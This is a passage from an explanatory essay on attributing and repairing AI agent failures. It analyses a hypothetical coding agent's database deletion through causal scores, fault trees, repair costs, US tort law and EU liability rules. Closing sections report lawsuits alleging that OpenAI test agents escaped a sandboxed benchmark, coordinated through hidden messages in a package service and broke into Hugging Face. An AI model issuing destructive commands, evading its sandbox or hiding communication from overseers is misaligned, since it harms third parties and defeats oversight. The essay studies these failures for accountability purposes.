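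A list of causes contains less information than a list of minimal sets. Even if VerifyMAS correctly reported all four factors in the deletion, an investigator couldn't tell whether all four were needed for the loss or whether the command and the credentials were enough. Nor could the investigator find out by changing one step at a time, because a preventing set such as the credentials and the filter can be found only by changing both in the same re-run.

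### Re-running a failure

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers can't tell from reading a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. They cite a study of 150 logs in which verification failures were also common in successful runs. To claim that something in an agent's history caused a failure, researchers should restore the system to an earlier moment, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue.

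It is easy to restore the system incompletely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a test environment at 24 points, in which tools failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. Each restored copy started with the original run's random seed, but the copies behaved differently from the original at 9 of the 24 points with the 5% failure rate and at 20 points with the 20% rate. The saved copies didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Adding that information removed every difference.

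Simpler checks would have missed the problem. Five restored copies always matched one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have trusted them. The final results also matched the original every time. The test did not use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an AI agent's behavior.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses re-runs to grade models that diagnose failures. The diagnosing model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent continues from there five times. Some agents would succeed on a second attempt anyway, so the researchers also repeat the original action five times and subtract that success rate. On 62 failures in a simulated online shop's back office, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

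This kind of test also exposes shortcuts, such as always blaming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of earlier test suites in which that shortcut was correct 67–96% of the time. In their own test, forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. They add that an action that repairs a run isn't necessarily the earliest cause of the failure. In the deletion, adding a filter at the last moment that even administrators couldn't override would save the data, but the absence of that filter isn't one of the four factors.

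### When no step is decisive

For 5 of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models could find a repair. The models may have missed a single repair that existed, or those runs may have needed two changes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can emerge from interactions between agents, outside any one organization's controls. Such a failure may have no single decisive step.

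An overdetermined failure can seem to have no cause if investigators change only one step at a time. Suppose the company had two coding agents, both with administrator credentials, and each issued the deletion command. Correcting only one agent would not save the data, but correcting both would. The two commands together fully explain the failure, and Audita would give each a score of 1/2.

Other failures come from many small contributions. Suppose twenty agents each add one error to a shared report, and ten errors are enough to make it useless. Preventing the failure requires correcting eleven agents, so each has a Chockler–Halpern score of 1/11. The scores are correct, but because they are equal, an investigator can't use them to decide which agent to examine first. Audita would also be slow to compute them because it searches every combination. It took 62 seconds with fourteen interacting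 candidates, and each additional one roughly doubles the time, so twenty would take more than an hour.

If each error only makes the report a little worse, there may be no moment at which it fails. Du and Chen exclude such gradual harms because Audita requires an outcome that becomes true at a particular time.

Testing the accumulated work is sometimes more useful than testing each step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to build on earlier work. This comparison allowed the researchers to identify the inherited code as a cause of failure without blaming any single edit. They attributed 48% of the later failures to the state of that code.

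A method that must always name a step will name one in these cases too. *CARE* (2026) describes a more cautious system for customer-service agents. Where possible, the system re-runs a failure while changing the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the cause still isn't clear, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", so that nobody retrains the model to work around a broken tool.

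## Which of the possible fixes should be chosen?

On every measure computed so far, nothing ranks above the model's command as a cause of the deletion, but repairing the model could still be a poor use of money. Suppose retraining the model to stop such commands costs 10 units, replacing the administrator credentials costs 1, keeping the filter on costs 2, and getting the reviewer to read every command costs 3. A minimal preventing set is a set of repairs that would have saved the data, but would not have done so if any one of them were left out. Of these sets, {m} costs 10, {p, f} costs 3 and {p, r} costs 4, so the cheapest option is to replace the credentials and keep the filter on, leaving the model as it is.

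The Chockler–Halpern score doesn't reflect this because it depends on how many changes are needed, not on how hard they are to make. The command scores 1 no matter how hard it is to prevent.

### Preventing the next failure

All three sets would have prevented a deletion that has already happened. The company also wants to prevent future deletions, which may come about differently. Suppose the four factors occur independently: m in 1% of tasks, p in 50%, f in 10% and r in 20%. The probability of losing the data in any one task is then

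0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0051,

or 51 failures per 10,000 tasks.

| What is repaired | Cost | Would it have saved the data this time? | Later failures per 10,000 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no | 51 | none |
| filter (f) | 2 | no | 50 | 2% |
| reviewer (r) | 3 | no | 50 | 2% |
| filter and reviewer | 5 | no | 50 | 2% |
| credentials (p) | 1 | no | 2 | 96% |
| credentials and filter | 3 | yes | 0 | 100% |
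| credentials and reviewer | 4 | yes | 0 | 100% |
| model (m) | 10 | yes | 0 | 100% |

Replacing the credentials alone would not have stopped the actual deletion, but it would prevent 49 of the next 51 deletions. In those 49, the agent has administrator credentials and at least one of the two checks works, so the deletion depends on the credentials. In one of the other two, the agent has ordinary credentials and both checks fail. In the last, all four factors are present, as in the actual deletion. The company is therefore investigating an unusual failure, and a fix chosen only for that failure may do little to prevent the common kind.

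The last row of the table assumes that a language model will never issue a destructive command, which a developer can hardly promise. If retraining makes the command ten times rarer, the failure rate falls to 5.1 per 10,000, a cut of 90%. Making administrator credentials ten times rarer, instead of abolishing them, would cut the rate by 86%. The same tenfold reduction works slightly better on the command because it belongs to both sufficient sets, but the credentials are far easier to change.

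The value of one repair can depend on which others the company has already made. Once the operator has replaced the credentials, repairing the filter prevents another 0.2 failures per 1,000 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the repair recovers its cost of 2 units if a failure costs more than 10 units. With the administrator credentials still in place, the same repair prevents only 0.1 failures, so a failure would have to cost more than 20 units.

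### Reiter's method

With four factors, we can list every option. Larger systems need a search method, and engineers often use one that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 for finding faulty components. It starts from conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all have been working, given what the system did. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal hitting set of the minimal conflict sets, which is a set that contains at least one component from each of them and would not if any component were removed. In an example from *Local Diagnosis*, a circuit's output shows that components Y and Z cannot both be working, so one diagnosis is that Y is faulty and the other is that Z is.

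Suppose someone investigating the deletion has no logs and knows only the formula and that the data is gone. The model cannot have behaved properly, so {m} is a conflict set. The credentials and the filter cannot both have been in order, and neither can the credentials and the reviewer, so {p, f} and {p, r} are also conflict sets. These three sets are the minimal preventing sets. The two possible diagnoses are their minimal hitting sets, {m, p} and {m, f, r}, which are also the minimal sufficient sets.

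Neither diagnosis is complete, because all four factors were present. Reiter's method looks for faults that explain the observation and leaves out any that the explanation doesn't need. That works well when faults are rare, but less well in a company where several safeguards have stopped working without anyone noticing.

Once the logs show which factors were present, the same method can find repairs. We now start from the sufficient sets and look for the cheapest set that hits them all:

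1. Take one sufficient set, say {m, p}. Any repair has to remove m or p, so open a branch for each, at costs of 10 and 1.
2. Follow the cheaper branch, p. The set {m, f, r} is still complete without p, so open a branch for each of its members: {p, f} at 3, {p, r} at 4 and {p, m} at 11.
3. Follow the cheapest open branch, {p, f}. No sufficient set remains complete, so stop.

Costs only rise along a branch, so the first finished branch gives the cheapest repair. Reiter's search tries smaller sets first, so it would have found {m} first.

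According to *DynamicHS* (2020), which speeds up this kind of search, the running time depends largely on how many checks the program makes and how hard each one is. For an AI agent, a single check could mean re-running the whole incident several times. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) notes that Reiter mainly had static systems in mind, and extends his theory to systems that change over time, as an agent's run does.

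### Fault trees and importance measures

Engineers who use fault trees work with the same two lists. They call a minimal sufficient set a minimal cut set. *BFL* (2022), which introduces a logic for asking questions about fault trees, also defines minimal path sets. If every member of a path set keeps working, the system works. For the deletion, these are the minimal preventing sets.

*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) explains that small cut sets point to a system's weak spots. Here the smaller set, {m, p}, is complete in 50 of every 10,000 tasks, and the larger set, {m, f, r}, in only 2. But size is only a rough guide to how often a set is complete. If only 1% of tasks used administrator credentials, {m, p} would be complete in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, half as often as {m, f, r}.

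Importance measures use these probabilities to rank factors. A factor's Birnbaum importance is the probability of failure when the factor is certainly present, minus the probability when it is certainly absent. The credentials have a Birnbaum importance of 0.0100 − 0.0002 = 0.0098. A factor's Fussell–Vesely importance is the proportion of failures in which at least one minimal cut set containing the factor is complete. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) calls this the most commonly used importance measure for fault trees.

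| Factor | Chockler–Halpern score | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Failures prevented by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| command (m) | 1 | 0.5100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| credentials (p) | 1/2 | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 96% |
| filter off (f) | 1/2 | 0.0010 | 0.04 | 2% |
| unread approval (r) | 1/2 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 2% |

The credentials and the filter tie on the Chockler–Halpern score, but the Fussell–Vesely importance of the credentials is 25 times higher. Fussell–Vesely importance is the more useful measure for a company planning repairs. For the credentials, it is slightly higher than the proportion of failures that replacing them would prevent, because it includes failures like the actual deletion, in which the other cut set was also complete.

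Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how common a factor is, so it is better for deciding which factors must not get worse. If the model started issuing destructive commands in 2% of tasks instead of 1%, the failure rate would double. The filter scores higher than the approval because its backup, the reviewer, is less reliable than the filter. The last column is the Birnbaum figure multiplied by the factor's own probability and divided by 0.0051.

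None of these measures includes the cost of a repair. Per unit spent, replacing the credentials prevents 49 failures per 10,000 tasks, repairing the model prevents about 5, and repairing the filter prevents 0.5.

### Is "the cause" whatever we can change?

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research on how people explain things to each other and finds that they pick one or two causes from a very large number. One philosophical view is that they pick the causes they could change.

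The philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave an early version of this view in 1940. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) describes three senses of "cause" that he distinguished. In one, the cause of a natural event is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent the event. In Collingwood's example, a car skids on a bend and overturns. The driver thinks the cause was taking the corner too fast, the road surveyor thinks it was the road surface, and the manufacturer thinks it was the car's design. Each picks the factor they could change next time. By the same reasoning, the command is the cause of the deletion for the developer, and the credentials are the cause for the operator.

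In a chapter on causal selection in Hilton's collection *Contemporary science and natural explanation* (1988), Germund Hesslow argued that which cause we select depends on what we compare the event with. If we compare the deletion with the operator's other tasks, half of which also used administrator credentials, the command stands out. If we compare it with the same command at a company that lost nothing, the operator's weak safeguards stand out. For someone choosing a repair, the useful comparison is with an arrangement they could adopt.

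David Lewis, who developed an influential theory of causation, set such choices aside and called them "principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward replies in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that they follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose. For example, the habit described earlier of favoring the more common of two factors when either would have been enough helps with planning. If a patient has two diseases that are each fatal, preventing the more common one would save more people in future.

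People's preference for the rarer of two necessary factors is less helpful for choosing a fix. In {m, p}, the rarer factor is the command, but removing either member breaks the set, so rarity is no reason to repair the command rather than the credentials. Woodward also suggests that the best target should depend on how easy it is to change, since lightning is rare but hard to prevent.

Woodward's example of a malnourished patient who dies of an infection is closer to the operator's problem. A coroner will probably record the infection as the cause of death. A public health worker may choose the malnutrition, because it would have let any of many infections kill the patient, and Woodward has some sympathy with this choice. Administrator credentials create a similar weakness. A bug in a script or a malicious instruction hidden in a file could destroy the database just as the model's mistake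 did, and retraining the model might not prevent either.

Critics object that this approach ties causation too closely to human abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the basic idea that if C causes E, changing C in the right way should change E. This is hard to apply to an earthquake, which nobody can produce or prevent. Woodward's broader theory of causation avoids the problem with hypothetical interventions that people need not be able to carry out. *On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation* argues that philosophers have misread Collingwood as a founder of such theories, and that this confuses what causation is with how we find out about it.

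A company planning repairs doesn't need to settle this dispute. It can call the credentials the best thing to fix without calling them "the cause", which would wrongly suggest that the other three factors didn't matter. The best thing to fix may also be missing from the list of factors, since the example treats the company's lack of a backup as background. It is worth checking what the analysis took for granted before choosing a repair.

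### Repairs that fail or backfire

Every repair in a minimal preventing set is needed, so if one fails, the others may not prevent the failure. Suppose each repair works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the events of the deletion recurred, repairing the credentials and the filter, {p, f}, would save the data with probability 0.81, and repairing the model, {m}, would save it with probability 0.9. Repairing the reviewer as well as the credentials and the filter raises 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. That set of three isn't minimal, but it costs 6 units and is almost as reliable as repairing the model, which costs 10. A repair plan may therefore need parts that an explanation should leave out.

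Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the company's software has a maintenance mode that turns off the filter and hides the text of commands from the reviewer. The filter could still be off in 10% of tasks and the reviewer could still approve commands unread in 20%, but both would now fail in 10% of tasks instead of 2%. This is hard to notice while the agent often has administrator credentials, because the failure rate rises only from 51 to 55 per 10,000. After the operator replaces the credentials, the rate falls to 10 instead of the expected 2. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and can handle it by adding the maintenance mode to the fault tree as a separate event. The maintenance mode then appears in a cut set whose only other member is the command.

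Some repairs make people less careful. Suppose the operator has replaced the credentials, the two checks fail independently, and the failure rate is 2 per 10,000. Halving the time the filter is off should reduce the rate to 1. But if the reviewer hears about the better filter and starts approving everything unread, the rate instead rises to 5.

Other repairs cause different problems. An agent with ordinary credentials may be unable to finish some legitimate work. If this stalls 1% of tasks, the operator gets 100 stalled tasks and 49 fewer deletions per 10,000 tasks. That is a good trade if losing the database is more than about twice as bad as a stalled task, which it surely is. The trade might not be worthwhile for a less serious failure. The formula for the deletion can't capture either kind of side effect, because it assumes that each factor can change while everything else stays the same.

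### Repairing AI agents in practice

Experiments with AI agents suggest that repairs often fail even after a careful diagnosis. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems doing web tasks. Restarting the task up to three times fixed 6.9% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its mistakes first, or giving it comments from a critic agent, did no better. A single intervention fixed 20.2% when made at a step with visible signs of trouble, and 3.7% when made at a random step. Good targeting and specific guidance helped a lot, but the experiment can't separate their effects, and about four out of five failures remained.

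A run that succeeds after a repair may not show that the repair worked. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, the agents had to find out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never found the records. In a fresh run, the agents gave the accepted answer of 30% but admitted that they had relied on general weather patterns. Chance can also make a run fail. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

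This is why Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of unrepaired re-runs. *MASIF* (2026) made a similar comparison for seven combinations of system and task, and repairs clearly helped in four. In another, re-running without any repair turned 42.1% of the failures into successes, and the repairs added no clear benefit. *CausalFlow* reports validated repairs for 42.7% of failed runs, but it sometimes validates a repair by predicting the outcome instead of re-running the task, which is weaker evidence.

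Canale and Soulis also found a repair that did harm. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its only mistake was an email with missing or incomplete content. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Another model changed a correct refund amount, and the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with two of five without any change.

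Correcting the original error may not fix the answer either. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) studied agents that look up information in several steps. The answer may stay the same after the original error is corrected, because a later step still contains the false information. Correcting that later step can fix the answer, even though the step only passed the error on.

These experiments mostly test whether a change fixes one particular failed run. By that standard, replacing the administrator credentials would be useless, because the deletion would still have happened. To discover that this change prevents 96% of later failures, researchers would have to test it on a representative sample of tasks, including many that had gone well.

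The best repair can also depend on which model continues the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, took a small language model's failed runs on household tasks in a text-based simulation. They tested possible one-step repairs by letting a model continue from each. When they chose repairs by watching a larger model continue instead of the small one, the small model's chance of success was 25 percentage points lower. In one run, the small model benefited most from going to the fridge at the start, while the larger model benefited most from doing so at step 20.

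A retrained version of the same model was an even worse guide. Choosing repairs for the original model based on the retrained version's attempts lowered the chance of success by 55 to 60 percentage points. The losses were much smaller on a customer-service test, where the choice of repair made little difference anyway. All the models that needed repairs were also small by current standards. Still, an operator that runs an older model should test a repair on that model, even if the developer has shown that it works on the newest one.

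## Who should answer for the failure?

Replacing the administrator credentials is the best single repair after the deletion, but that doesn't mean the operator should pay for the loss. Suppose the company stored files for its customers, who lost files worth $1.2 million and now sue all four parties. A court would ask whether each party's conduct was a cause of the loss, whether it breached a duty, and what share of the loss the party must bear. A causal score helps mainly with the first question, so a party can have the highest score and still owe nothing if it breached no duty.

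The example uses US negligence law and assumes that the customers have a valid claim. In a real case, contracts between the parties could override much of what follows, and courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

### More than one sufficient cause

US courts normally use the but-for test, which would clear everyone except the developer. Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010), an American Law Institute summary of injury law, contains an exception for several sufficient causes. A Restatement isn't binding, but courts often follow it. Under Section 27, if several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at that time without the others, each counts as a cause. For example, if two campers leave separate fires burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone,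 both campers count as causes.

The deletion is a little harder, because the credentials could not have destroyed anything alone. The commentary to Section 27 covers this kind of case too. In its example, three people lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. It took the weight of at least two of them to move the car, and the Restatement counts all three as causes. By the same reasoning, the credentials, the idle filter and the unread approval are all causes of the deletion, along with the command. The NESS test gives the same list.

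Section 27 is close to Chockler and Halpern's method, except that a court applying it doesn't count how many changes would make an act decisive. Section 36 of the Restatement separately excuses someone whose negligence made only a trivial contribution to a sufficient set. Because Section 27 requires the acts to be sufficient at the same time, an approval that arrived after the data was gone would not be a cause.

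### Careless or merely involved?

A party that causes a loss is negligent only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Skipping the precaution is careless if the burden is smaller.

The costs and probabilities from the discussion of repairs let us apply this test to 1,000 tasks, taking each party's precaution separately.

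| Precaution | Cost in units | Failures prevented | Worth taking if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary credentials (operator) | 1 | 4.9 | 0.2 units |
| retrained model (developer) | 10 | 5.1 | 2 units |
| working filter (vendor) | 2 | 0.1 | 20 units |
| attentive reviewer (reviewer) | 3 | 0.1 | 30 units |

At $10,000 a unit, the customers lost 120 units, and all four parties were careless under Hand's formula. If the loss had been only 15 units, the vendor and the reviewer would have passed the test. The vendor's excuse would be odd, though, because it would depend on the operator's carelessness. With ordinary credentials, the filter's threshold would have been only 10 units, and the vendor would have failed. Courts do not apply Hand's formula mechanically, and a vendor that had promised a working filter could still be in breach of contract.

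The developer's liability in negligence depends on what it could have done. It owes nothing if no affordable training would have made the command rarer and releasing the model was reasonable, even though its Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility is still 1.

### Who pays first?

If all four parties were careless, then under the Restatement's volume on *Apportionment of Liability* (2000), courts first separate any damage that only some of them caused. The data was a single loss, so there is nothing to separate here. A jury then assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, considering how risky its conduct was, whether it knew or cared about the risk, and how strong the causal connection to the loss was.

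That last factor seems to allow for a degree of responsibility, but the Restatement gives no formula for one. Its commentary mentions how remote the connection was, when each party acted, and how the harm compares with the risks each party created, but it does not mention counting sufficient sets.

Suppose the jury assigns 20% to the developer, 50% to the operator, 20% to the vendor and 10% to the reviewer, because the operator knew that its credentials overrode both checks. What the customers can collect now depends on the state:

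- **Several liability:** each party owes only its own share, so the customers must collect from all four.
- **Joint and several liability:** the customers can collect the whole $1.2 million from any one party, which can then seek contribution from the others, up to their shares.

Customers who can choose whom to sue will probably sue whoever has money or insurance. If that is the vendor, it pays $1.2 million and then recovers $960,000 from the other three, which leaves it with its own $240,000 share. But the operator has just lost all its customers' data and may well go bankrupt, in which case the vendor recovers nothing from it.

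| Party | Chockler–Halpern score | Deegan–Packel share of the loss | Jury's share | Final cost if the vendor pays and the operator is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| developer | 1 | $500,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| operator | 1/2 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| vendor | 1/2 | $200,000 | $240,000 | $840,000 |
| reviewer | 1/2 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The vendor pays first and ends up paying three and a half times as much as the developer, although the developer's command was the only but-for cause. Under several liability, the customers would instead go without the operator's $600,000. Some states divide that amount among the remaining defendants in proportion to their shares. The developer and the vendor would then each pay $480,000 in total, and the reviewer $240,000. Other states mix the rules. California, for example, makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but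 only severally liable for harms such as pain and suffering.

Joint and several liability seems unfair to the vendor, but the alternative is worse for the customers, who did nothing wrong. Under this rule, they also don't have to work out the relationship among the four parties before anyone pays.

If the reviewer is the operator's employee, the operator is normally liable for the reviewer's carelessness at work, which brings its total to 60%. If the operator sues the others over its own losses, its share of the fault can reduce or bar its recovery. In California it would recover half. Some states bar a claimant who is at least 50% at fault, and others bar only those above 50%, so one percentage point can decide whether the operator recovers half its losses or nothing.

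### Fault or causal contribution?

A court could avoid the jury's guesswork by dividing the damages with one of the causal formulas. The result would be more predictable only if everyone agreed on the formula, because the operator would owe $240,000 under Holler's index and $400,000 under the average over preventing sets.

Causal shares treat careful and reckless parties alike. Under the Deegan–Packel index, the developer owes $500,000 whether it spent years training the model not to delete databases or never considered the problem. Dividing damages by fault alone can charge two equally careless parties the same amount even when one of them barely affected the outcome. It also doesn't settle how much a party should pay when it is liable without having been careless, as manufacturers sometimes are. The Restatement's approach is vague, but it considers both conduct and causal connection. A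 causal score could be useful evidence for the jury, as long as someone explains what it measures.

### Charging the cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody else has to spend more on a worse one.

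For the deletion, this seems to be the operator, because replacing the credentials is the cheapest repair and would prevent most later failures. Replacing them would not have prevented this deletion, but Calabresi was more interested in types of accident than in particular accidents.

Charging only the operator, however, would let the vendor save 2 units by leaving the filter off and never pay for the consequences, even though a working filter can still be worth its cost after the operator has fixed the credentials. The rule works best when one precaution makes the others unnecessary. The party charged also has to know that a cheap precaution is available to it. An operator that doesn't know its credentials override the filter won't change them, and the developer might be able to warn every operator for less than it would cost them all to find out.

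Many philosophers of law object that people should pay because they have done wrong, not because charging them would be useful. If each customer could have kept a second copy of the files for almost nothing, the customers may be the cheapest cost avoiders, and the rule would then leave them with the whole loss while four careless parties pay nothing. If a new technique made retraining cheaper than changing the credentials, the bill for later accidents would move from the operator to the developer, even if both behaved as before.

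Calabresi accepted part of this, since he treated justice as a constraint on the search for lower costs. The objection is strongest against fines and punishment, which imply that someone deserves them. It is weaker against compensation, because the loss already exists and somebody has to bear it. If all the parties are equally blameless, we can't use desert to choose who bears the loss, and the cost of prevention is a sensible way to decide. But it seems wrong to ignore differences in blame where they exist.

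### Many hands and the nearest human

All of this assumes the customers can find out who did what. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used "the problem of many hands" to describe the difficulty of identifying who is morally responsible for a government's decisions when many officials contribute in different ways. He wanted to judge each official by what that person did and could have known, rather than automatically blame the person at the top or blame only the organization as a whole. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software in 1996, pointing out that programs combine parts from many people and companies, and that people who might otherwise answer for a failure can blame the computer.

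The problem of many hands is how to identify the people responsible for a failure, who may well exist. The responsibility gap described earlier is the further possibility that no one is responsible.

When responsibility is hard to trace, people may blame whoever is most visible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even with little control, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

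Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over at once. Public accounts of both cases heavily emphasized human error.

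The same pattern appeared again after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis, but federal investigators also criticized Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers.

Elish's cases show how blame can shift onto an operator, but a few chosen accidents are not enough to establish how often this happens. Experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues add some support for such a shift, since people rated a human teammate as more responsible when the other teammate was an AI system.

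In the deletion, the reviewer is the obvious crumple zone, because they touched the command last and their click is in the log. A reviewer who had to approve hundreds of commands a day may have had no realistic chance to read them. The reviewer has some protection from claims for money, because customers would rather sue a company than an employee with few savings. But having few savings doesn't protect the reviewer from being fired or prosecuted.

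### The European rules

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive that replaces rules from 1985, instead places the loss on manufacturers, who are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court must also consider whether it failed to do so, which counts against the vendor of an idle filter. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

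The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by that date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The 1985 rules still cover older products, but a product that is substantially modified through a software update or continued learning counts as newly released.

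If the developer's agent and the vendor's filter are both defective and both caused the loss, the two companies are jointly and severally liable. The one that pays can seek recourse against the other under national law. However, a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component can agree in advance not to seek recourse against that firm.

The directive doesn't apply to the reviewer, and it applies to the operator only if the operator substantially modified the agent and then put it into service or on the market. The developer and the vendor can't reduce what they owe a customer by pointing to the administrator credentials, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, although the injured person's own fault can. The party that the jury in the US example blamed most may therefore owe nothing under the directive, but customers could still sue it under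 national law.

The directive requires courts to presume a causal link in two situations. The first is when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. The second is when technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show this difficulty.

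Defendants can rebut either presumption. Because the loss was overdetermined, the vendor would argue that the data would have been lost even with the filter on. The directive requires a causal link but contains no equivalent of Section 27, so the success of that argument would depend on how national courts treat several sufficient causes. A presumption helps a claimant who doesn't know what happened, but it is less useful when the parties agree on what happened and dispute whether it counts as causing the loss.

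The company could not use the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. A customer who lost family photos might have a claim, but not if a free backup existed, because then there would be no material loss. The customer's claim would therefore depend on the missing backup, which has been a background detail in the example.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. If certain conditions were met, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. This could have helped customers sue a careless operator as well as a manufacturer. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October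 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. One Green member wants a law that also covers testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened before any commercial release.

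### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing, after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against dangers to a whole community. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, comparing the case to a car or toy built or tested without proper safeguards.

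In its complaint, the state mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, tested the models in an environment they could escape, and missed signs that they had already escaped. If OpenAI should have expected such behavior, blaming "rogue" agents doesn't relieve it of responsibility, because the agents' decisions are part of the risk that made the testing careless. The state also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

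In its suit over the Hugging Face hack, California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. This puts the focus on OpenAI's own conduct, so the state doesn't have to divide a loss among everyone who contributed to it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, so a full list of causes would include weaknesses outside OpenAI. In a suit for damages, a court might have to weigh those weaknesses.

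The California Attorney General's press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), echoes Calabresi in arguing that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Securing one company's tests is probably cheaper than defending every computer connected to the internet. But the complaint presents the point as a matter of responsibility, and the argument from desert leads to the same defendant if the allegations are true.

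OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In negligence law, following common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense, since a whole industry can be careless. Public nuisance law can also hold one contributor liable for a harm that many contributed to. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies jointly and severally liable for cleaning up lead paint in older homes, although other companies had also sold it.

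Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits sued a wider set of defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies together. Florida chose a narrower set in June, when it sued over ChatGPT's safety. Its suit named OpenAI's chief executive personally and included claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

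## What should overseers learn from the failure?

Courts can decide who should answer for a failure, but overseers (regulators, company boards and safety teams) also have to decide what to change. A true explanation can mislead them if it leaves out other causes. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and investigators explained the same events differently.

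### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret code called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But many left messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also found a way onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

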